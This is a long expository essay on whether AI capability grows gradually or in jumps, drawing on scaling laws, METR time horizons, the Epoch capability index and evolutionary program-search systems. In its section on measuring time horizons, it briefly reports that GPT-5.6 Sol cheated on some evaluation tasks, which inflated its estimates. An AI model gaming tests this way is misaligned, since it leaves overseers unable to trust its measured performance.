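Most comparisons of model sizes use one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size. The runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. The researchers trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that did badly.

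This can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%, and larger models succeed more often.

| Model | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Possible scores from one run per size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Small | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| Medium | 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| Large | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| Largest | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

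The jump in the last column could easily have appeared at a different size. The two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. They also found a real threshold, since no run succeeded below a minimum number of layers or attention heads. Just above that minimum, only a few did.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in an actual language model with 500 million weights, but they reset only part of it and trained it further. Nobody can afford hundreds of full training runs at the largest sizes, so it is unclear how much luck affects the leading models.

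### How many jumps make a smooth curve

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as resources grow. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used form:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *e* + *a*/*N*ᵅ + *b*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of training data. The constant *e* is the loss that would remain no matter how large *N* and *D* became. Researchers estimate it and the other constants from smaller training runs.

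In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain how this smooth curve could be the sum of many small jumps. They assume that a network learns separate skills, which they call quanta, starting with the most useful, and that the *k*th skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/*k*ᵅ⁺¹. If every skill lowers the loss equally wherever it applies, the avoidable loss after *n* skills is proportional to the sum of the shares of the skills not yet learned, which is roughly proportional to 1/*n*ᵅ. A network with twice as many weights has room for twice as many skills, so the avoidable loss follows the same power law as networks grow.

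Each jump is tiny compared with the total loss. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, which means the thousandth skill removes only about 0.008% of the remaining avoidable loss. A model could go from never doing something to always doing it with no visible change in the scaling curve.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" used an artificial problem with 500 subtasks to test whether many sudden gains can add up to smooth improvement. Each subtask asked whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. The frequency of the subtasks followed a power law, so some appeared much more often than others. The networks learned each subtask suddenly, generally starting with the most common, while the average loss fell smoothly.

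The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 predictions by the smallest Pythia model into groups that seemed to use the same skill. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24. The predicted value was 1.08, but the measurement is uncertain by at least 0.2. Most predictions improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one, which could mean that they depend on several skills or that learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that everything a network learns is discrete "probably our riskiest".

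Later theories have kept parts of the quantization model. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law from the structure of the data but suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training time. Smooth scaling laws are therefore compatible with many hidden jumps but are not evidence that such jumps occur.

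### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Predicting the loss is much easier than predicting performance on a particular task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. Some of the other 28 had sudden breakthroughs, but in others performance got worse with scale, fluctuated or had no clear trend.

Forecasters cannot extrapolate from the scores of small models if those scores are all zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) address this problem by making the test easier. In the simplest version, they show the model part of a worked solution. They measure how accuracy changes with model size and the amount of help, fit one curve to all the results, and use it to predict a larger model's accuracy without help.

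On school mathematics problems, one series of models scored close to zero without hints until training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. Models given half the words of each solution scored above 7% with a thousandth of that training compute. The most accurate forecast used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model, given the solution, influenced each token. This forecast used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the accuracy of one trained with 10²³, and it was correct to within 3 percentage points. The larger model scored 25.9%, and an ordinary scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low.

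Across three mathematics and general-knowledge tests, hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3. At least some emergent abilities are therefore predictable from models that seem to lack them. But the method requires someone to choose the task in advance and supply solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues left out cases in which even the largest model scored zero, so their headline results don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

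### Why one jump need not be a general one

These plateaus have some of the same causes as those in the evolutionary models. An induction head is of little use without the head that supports it, just as one mutation may be useless without another. Chance also affects the timing, so similar networks can jump at very different points or not at all.

Unlike the simulated walks with inversions, the networks that researchers have studied in detail kept changing during the plateau. Gradient descent was already building the new ability, so a copy saved late in the plateau was closer to the jump than an early one. But a developer who doesn't know what to measure can't tell such a network from one that will never learn the task.

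People who use only finished models also don't see many of these jumps. In the large models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed about 1–2% of the way through training. Users may notice a jump between successive models, depending partly on how much larger the next one is.

A jump on one task has little effect on a broad average. If an index gives equal weight to 50 tests, a rise from 10% to 90% on one of them adds only 1.6 points. The new ability may still matter a great deal, especially if it is dangerous. For general capability to jump, many tasks would have to depend on the same missing skill, or many skills would have to appear at the same time. Induction heads come closest to such a general jump, because copying patterns helps with almost any text, but they produced only a small bump in the overall loss.

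## Measures of AI capability over time

Baciak and colleagues divide the history of AI into punctuated eras. They place the early boundaries decades apart and the latest, at GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1, only about two years apart. They call this acceleration "the defining signature" of punctuated equilibrium in AI.

Historians of almost any subject divide recent decades into shorter periods than remote ones, so the periods in AI's history may seem to get shorter only because people remember recent events in more detail. This trend also fits punctuated equilibrium awkwardly, because shorter periods leave less time for stasis.

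### Eras chosen in hindsight

Their main numerical evidence is the change of slope in the Epoch Capabilities Index near April 2024. They also cite a similar change in the length of the software tasks AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had found that this length was doubling every seven months. In 2024 it began to double every four months, which raised growth from about 3.3-fold to eightfold a year. Both measures were already rising before the change, and neither jumped when its growth rate changed.

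The date, April 2024, doesn't match the eras well either, since it is five months before the release of o1, the nearest boundary. Baciak and colleagues reply that reasoning models were only the most visible part of a broader shift in training methods. That may be true, but a theory is hard to refute if a break supports it whether or not it falls at a boundary. The choice of boundaries is just as flexible. They include ChatGPT, which Baciak and colleagues themselves say was not primarily a technical advance, but not Deep Blue's victory in 1997 or the 2022 finding that developers had been training many large models on too little data.

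Baciak and colleagues propose a formal test. Let *p* be each AI system's share of all use, and let *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*. This quantity, called entropy, is high when many systems share the market evenly. A punctuation occurs when *H* rises faster than some critical rate. Suppose three systems have 90%, 5% and 5% of use, which gives an *H* of 0.39. If a rival cuts its prices and the shares become 50%, 30% and 20%, *H* rises to 1.03, although no system has become more capable. If one system then improves so much that the shares return to 90%, 5% and 5%, *H* falls back to 0.39, and by this definition no punctuation has occurred. The test therefore measures changes in how use is spread among systems and can miss a leap in capability. Its calibration is left to future work.

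Their main forecast is that the next transition will come from a well-coordinated system of specialised models rather than a larger model. They give no date, measure or size for it. One figure in their paper also suggests gradual change. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of unaided work by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code rose smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

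### Putting many tests on one scale

The research group Epoch AI built its index because single tests become useless once models approach full marks. The index combines each model's scores on at least four tests from a pool of more than three dozen. It uses item-response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams, to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together.

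In a simple version, a model's expected score is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where *x* is its ability minus the test's difficulty. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test and model B scores 88%, which puts B 2 units above A. On a harder test, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, which puts C 2 units above B. C is therefore 4 units above A, even though A and C took different tests.

Epoch AI set the scale of its index by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. A point has no meaning outside the index, so a steady rise in points does not necessarily mean a steady rise in usefulness.

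In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting reasoning models and to earlier kinds of model. Scores rose by 14 points a year for the reasoning models and 6 for the others. The best model in these data, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is as wide as five months of progress at the recent rate, so a jump equal to a month or two of progress would not be visible in the scores.

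The reasoning line offers a small test of whether progress is predictable. Epoch AI fitted it to models released up to June 2026 and extended it, reaching 166 in late September. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead at about that time with a score of 166. OpenAI had announced the model as "a new generation of intelligence", but its score was on the existing trend. The line reaches 168 in mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174.

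A single score doesn't show how a model's performance differs between fields. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on mathematics, a record, but only 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The scores also change slightly as Epoch AI adds results. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had 161 points in the September data and 162 in Lee's comparison.

The pace may have changed again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research there. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its central estimate was that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

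Epoch AI's scores show that Anthropic's progress sped up. Its best score rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, then by about 22 a year until June 2026. Some of the speedup was catching up, since Anthropic began the later period 3 points behind the leader. If the whole frontier has accelerated, that is again a faster rate of progress rather than a sudden jump after a plateau.

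### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR expresses capability in a unit that people can picture. The suite it introduced in January 2026 contains 228 software tasks, from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Professionals attempted each task, typically about four times in total, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it relied on an expert's figure instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an AI agent then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to its results:

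log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. If *β* is 0.7 and the 50% horizon is two hours, the agent succeeds on 89% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 11% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about half an hour.

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

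The horizon has grown from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 ten weeks later. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls the last figure very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The rise from 5 to 12 hours is 1.26 doublings, or five months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. By these estimates, Opus 4.6 was about two and a half months early, but the interval also allows for no jump.

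Forecasts made in advance are a better test than eras identified afterwards. In 2025, some people expected a burst of progress from a large expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on whether its answers succeed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought this might produce an eight-hour time horizon by August, but the actual horizon was a little over two hours. It had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run, and he saw no very large jumps.

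Cotra erred in the opposite direction. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she considered that much too conservative, and a faster trend than she had expected was enough to explain the error.

By then METR's suite was running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes, and METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. Small decisions in the analysis also affect the results more in this range. When METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

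Cheating is another difficulty in measuring time horizons. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and METR estimated its horizon at about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust, but plotting the highest would have shown a very large jump.

The growth rate is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons and their doubling time to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, a possible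 bias that remains untested.

METR released an update in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that such progress is becoming harder to measure.

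### A unit that stretches

Doubling the time a task takes humans does not necessarily make it harder for an AI by the same amount each time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that it does. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs to improve much less to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

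Steady improvement can look like a burst if difficulty rises unevenly with task length. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year, 30-minute tasks are half a unit harder than 2-minute tasks, and each further doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty. The time horizon then grows fifteenfold in six months and afterwards doubles once a year.

The leading models crossed this stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so it may explain some of the acceleration in 2024 that Baciak and colleagues cite. It can't explain all of the recent rapid growth, because the horizon kept growing quickly well above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

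### Why single tests shoot up

Scores on individual tests often rise far more abruptly than the general measures. QbitAI reported that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues found a best score of 2.5% when they introduced it in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

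A steady rise in ability produces such a curve whenever the questions in a test are about equally hard. The table applies the same formula as before to an invented series of models whose ability rises by 2 units a year. All the questions in the narrow test have a difficulty of 10, and those in the broad test are spread evenly from 0 to 20.

| Year | Ability | Narrow test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|---|
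| 1 | 4 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 2 | 6 | 2% | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 12% | 40% |
| 4 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 12 | 88% | 60% |
| 6 | 14 | 98% | 70% |
| 7 | 16 | 99.8% | 80% |

Scores on the narrow test appear static for two years, rise sharply from 12% to 88%, and then appear static again. Scores on the broad test rise by ten points every year. The narrow test produces the flat ends because it can't distinguish between models that fail nearly everything or between models that pass nearly everything, and all-or-nothing scoring makes the middle of the curve even steeper.

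Test makers also tend to aim just beyond what current models can do, because an easy test would be out of date immediately. Scores on a new test therefore often start near zero, and if the questions are similar in difficulty, scores will rise sharply when models reach that level.

On the formula's scale, the score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose 6.6 units in 14 months, and the score on the Remote Labor Index rose 3.3 units in 13 months. Two scores can't show whether the rise between them was sudden, but the Remote Labor Index also has an intermediate value. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored about 21%. The rise to 21% was 2.3 units over most of a year, and the rise from there to 41% was about 1 more. That last step is large for successive models, but the score had already risen eightfold before it.

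Sudden jumps on individual tests may be weak evidence about general capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model came close to the maximum score on two difficult tests, but its score on the Epoch index was in line with the trend.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, tested whether AI abilities surge on a narrow set of tasks at a time ("crashing waves") or improve on many tasks together (a "rising tide"). Instead of specialised tests, it used ordinary office work, drawing more than 6,000 text-based tasks that a language model could in principle do from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of the results.

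The difference depends on how sharply success falls as tasks get harder, which METR's formula represents with *β*. If a new model's horizon is eight times as long and *β* is 0.7, success on tasks at the old horizon rises from 50% to 89%, while success on much easier tasks hardly changes because models already pass them. If *β* is 0.1, success at the old horizon rises from 50% to 57%, and success on tasks of most other lengths also rises by a few points.

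Mertens and colleagues found little evidence of waves. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. They project that if recent trends continue, models will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. As a rough check, extending the rise from 60% to 70% at a constant rate in log-odds gives about 92% at the start of 2030, which is within their projected range.

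Their result is good evidence against surges in this kind of work over those five quarters, but it can't rule out surges elsewhere. A test on which models already score 60% leaves little room for a leap from failure to success, and the choice of tasks excluded work that language models could not attempt. Some surges may also have happened before 2024.

In April 2026, MIT FutureTech observed that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, one kind of work outside the sample. By November, the best model on the Remote Labor Index was failing at less than 60%. Success rates may well rise more steeply for whole projects than for short office tasks, because projects involve many steps and more than text, and any serious fault can lose the client.

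### Standards that no model has met

Some measures of real work remain at zero. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none of the models met the standard it expects of an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the six included the two top models on the Epoch index.

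A row of zeros like this could end in a sudden change. Graded marks from the same judges would give more warning, because they would show whether a model fell slightly short or missed completely.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He compared time horizons inferred from the Epoch index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

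Impossible tasks could explain some of the gap. If 15% of real tasks are impossible for anyone, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With *β* at 0.7, that alone would cut its 80% horizon to about a quarter. The full gap is a factor of 33, so much of it probably comes from the difference between tidy test problems and ordinary work. For a forecaster, the slower growth inside OpenAI matters more than the gap, because it suggests that progress on benchmarks reaches real work late and gradually.

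### A few large inventions or many small ones

Another way to look for punctuation is to measure training efficiency. A new method that reaches the same loss with half the compute doubles efficiency. If a few inventions supplied most of the gains, that would seem to favour the view of Baciak and colleagues, who start an era with the transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known innovations from small networks and measured how much efficiency fell. Together these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature added less than another tenfold, which left most of the estimated improvement unexplained.

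Gundlach and colleagues explained much of the remainder by training networks of different sizes. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older design for processing text, grew with the amount of compute, while many other innovations helped about equally at every scale. With this difference included, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it due to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

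One invention can keep increasing efficiency for years as compute grows. As a hypothetical example, suppose the avoidable loss falls as 1/*C*⁰·⁰⁵ for the old design and as 1/*C*⁰·⁰⁶ for the new one, where *C* is compute and the two are equal at *C* = 1. To match the new design at compute *C*, the old one needs *C*¹·², so the new design is *C*⁰·² times as efficient. That advantage is about fourfold at *C* = 1,000, sixteenfold at a million and 63-fold at a billion.

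The gains therefore came mostly from one source, but they arrived gradually. The new design offered almost no advantage when it was invented, and its value rose smoothly as developers bought more compute. The transformer is a better boundary between periods than ChatGPT, but it marks the start of faster progress rather than a sudden jump. The next such invention might also look unimportant in small experiments.

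These estimates depend on extrapolating from small networks to large ones and on which older method is the baseline. They don't establish how concentrated the gains have been since 2023.

### The flattest year at the frontier

One stretch of the Epoch index resembles a plateau followed by a jump. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no model overtook it for 352 days, a record according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The table lists the models that took the lead over the next two years.

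| Model | Release | Score | Gain | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 | 38 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 84 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
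| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |

The wait was longer than would usually happen by chance. Seventeen models took the lead between GPT-4's release and June 2026, one every 70 days on average. If records arrived at random at a constant rate, there would be only about a 6% chance that any of the 17 waits would be that long.

During that year, however, Anthropic's best model rose from 119.5 in July 2023 to 126.5 the following February, so a rival was catching up while the leader did not improve. Measurement error may also explain part of the plateau. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 scored only 121.9. If the original model's true score was also near 122, the frontier gained more than 4 points during the apparent plateau.

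The two steps that followed were unusually large, but less striking when measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, as AI Impacts does. Between March 2023 and June 2024 the frontier rose by about 3 points a year. At that rate, the combined gain from o1-mini and o1 equals a little under four years of progress. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for non-reasoning models, it equals about a year and a half. Both figures are well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires, though a lead that long is hard to achieve in a field that moves this fast. o1-mini alone looks like a 20-year leap only when compared with the flat year, in which the frontier rose 0.3 points, and a single year is too short to establish a trend.

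The frontier kept rising after the burst instead of returning to stasis. Between March 2025 and June 2026 it rose ten more times, by at most 3.2 points each time, at an overall rate of 15 points a year.

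## AI programs that do research by variation and selection

Some AI programs use variation and selection as their method, whereas most research resembles evolution only loosely. A language model writes altered versions of a computer program, an automatic test scores them, and the model then alters the best versions to produce the next ones. The software can save every attempt, including the failures.

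Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, presented an early system of this kind, Google DeepMind's FunSearch. AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its loop:

1. A person supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any program.
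2. The system picks programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
5. The system adds the best working programs to the database and returns to step 2.

The database also preserves variety. OpenEvolve, an open-source system that *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses for comparison, divides its programs among several "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. A program that is worse than the overall best can therefore survive long enough to lead to a better one.

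Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why it helps to search among programs. Suppose the task is to draw as many lines as possible between 50 points without creating a triangle or a four-sided loop. A conventional search adds or removes one line at a time and can get stuck on a local peak. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve can instead edit a program that draws the lines, so changing one instruction may change the structure of the whole figure.

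AlphaEvolve can also evolve programs that search for solutions. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best solution so far, so one slow call to the language model can lead to millions of quick trials. On 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and beat it in several.

### Why the proposals are not blind

A language model has learned from existing code which changes tend to work, and its prompt can include the scores of the parent programs. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals from its stronger models, compared with the millions FunSearch needed from small ones, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

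Georgiev and colleagues also compared two models within AlphaEvolve. On one problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls as the stronger one, which suggests that its proposals were about half as likely to help. Using it still cost less, because the stronger model was 15 to 30 times as expensive per token. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate solutions.

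Information can also end a stall. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to remove as many points as possible from a *q* × *q* grid while preserving a certain geometric property, and it stalled after removing roughly *q* log *q* points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that removing about *q*³ᐟ² was possible, without explaining how. It immediately found solutions of that order and eventually matched the known result. For *q* = 10,201, the hint increased the number of points removed about elevenfold, ignoring constant factors.

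A model's prior knowledge can also narrow the search. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models alter a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Random edits did not show this pattern. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) reports that language models search greedily, which works when there are many good solutions but does worse than classical optimisers when the best one is isolated.

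### What the improvement curves look like

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran the same search loop with 15 language models on eight tasks, such as finding a short route through 60 cities. Each run had 30 generations of ten proposals. The strongest searchers often found a new best solution, usually a small improvement on the last. Weaker ones made occasional breakthroughs and then stagnated, a pattern closer to that of random mutation. How often a model found a new best solution explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its performance without the search did.

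Better proposals therefore made progress steadier. But 300 proposals cover only the early part of a search, and even there most records came in the first generations. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were also well behind the frontier by 2026.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examines 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on 16 tasks. The paper calls the typical curve "jackpot-then-flat". The median run found its best program about halfway through on programming contest problems and three-quarters of the way through on mathematical problems. The best program was typically four to six edits away from the starting program, so most proposals did not contribute to it.

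The most common edits adjusted numbers in the program. Only about 10% of edits replaced a core part of the algorithm, but these had about 1.5 times the odds of raising the score. Edits that added or removed an outside software library had 3.6 times the odds and made up only about 1% of the total.

Some of the stalls came from the way the systems searched. About 30% of the lines they added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted, and this share grew during nearly every run. The systems were also poor at adjusting numbers, despite spending so much effort on it. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numbers with a conventional optimiser, using 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run. One run had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, but tuning one of its earlier programs gave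 0.886, so the run had not reached the limit of its designs.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on luck by repeating the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically scored 76% as high as the original. The researchers conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible. However, a program that scored 76% as high as the new record would have beaten the old one only if the breakthrough had raised the score by about a third or more.

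### An agent that rewrites its own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the agent that writes the code. They started with a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from its archive. The agent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then scores the new agent on a coding test and keeps it in the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

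Over 80 iterations, performance on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On a second test, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model did not change, so the gains came from better tools and procedures.

The system did worse without its archive, when each new agent had to build on the latest version. It also did worse when the initial agent made all the changes, which suggests that improved agents were better at making further improvements. An agent's score may not show how useful its descendants will be, just as the fitness of an *E. coli* population did not show how close it was to using citrate. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore guides its search by the performance of whole lines of descent. The original system's rules for choosing parents were fixed, but according to *Hyper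 Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some later systems can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

These programs don't always need a store of varied solutions. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for $28 from a system that kept only its current best program and made one model call per iteration. Its starting program tried many initial arrangements of circles, which may have supplied enough variety. Pelleriti and colleagues also cite work by Gideoni, Risi and Gal in which simple methods matched elaborate evolutionary systems.

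In their own tuning test, a conventional optimiser could often replace the language model late in a mathematical run, but the optimiser needed a program that the model had already written.

### The landscapes these programs search

In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mapped the programs that such searches visited on six tasks, with up to 2,000 evaluations per run. They treated two programs as neighbours if the language model had produced one from the other, so the landscape depends on the model as well as the task. On one route-planning task, the average program had 2.2 neighbours with one model and 4.8 with another.

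The landscapes looked rugged, with many local peaks of similar height and no general slope towards the best region. But Liu and colleagues judged this mainly from plots. Their maps also contain only programs that a search produced, so a program that looks like a peak may have better neighbours that the model never proposed.

The distribution of scores also differed greatly between tasks. On most of the packing and routing tasks, about 80% of programs scored in the best fifth of the range. On a task about driving a car up a mountain, almost all programs did either badly or very well, so any search method would probably improve in a sudden jump.

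### Public contests

In some public contests, people and AI agents do this kind of search together. Anyone can submit a change, and if it beats the best score, the new code becomes the version to beat. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) analysed several of these contests. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and August 2026, 92 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 40 seconds.

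Six steps each cut the time by more than 20%, and five of them were among the first twelve records. The median step cut it by 1.2%. How much the early steps mattered depends on how you measure it.

| | First 10 steps | Other 81 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 45 minutes to about 7 | About 7 minutes to 40 seconds |
| Share of all seconds saved | 85% | 15% |
| Share of progress on a logarithmic scale | 43% | 57% |

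The early steps cut the time about sixfold and the later ones about elevenfold, so many small improvements produced a larger proportional reduction than the large early ones. The size of a step also depends on how changes were grouped into records, since 36 of the 92 records combined two or more distinct changes.

In another contest, QSB, entrants tried to speed up a defence against quantum attacks. The fifth improvement came on the second day and raised the speed by 159%, but the median gain was 1.35%. These records don't include the resources each step used or the number of failed attempts, so they can't be used to work out how many attempts each plateau lasted.

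Later entrants often reused earlier ideas. Muon, a method for updating a network's weights, first appeared in the third speedrun record, and 11 later records modified it, ten of them from other contributors. This doesn't prove that the later gains needed Muon. A contest on mathematical proofs allowed a stricter test of whether later work depended on earlier work. Zanolini and Le deleted an earlier solver's contribution from 24 later proofs, after which 22 no longer worked and the other two timed out. The later solvers might have been able to write the missing parts themselves.

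### Épi's 120 records

*Épi* (Huang, Xu et al., 2026) reports 120 record-setting results from an AI research agent that ran for a few days on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The agent pursues several approaches on separate branches and can return to an abandoned one. It keeps notes on what worked and what failed, and a second model reviews its progress. A fixed program checks whether each result beats the best published value by a minimum margin set in advance.

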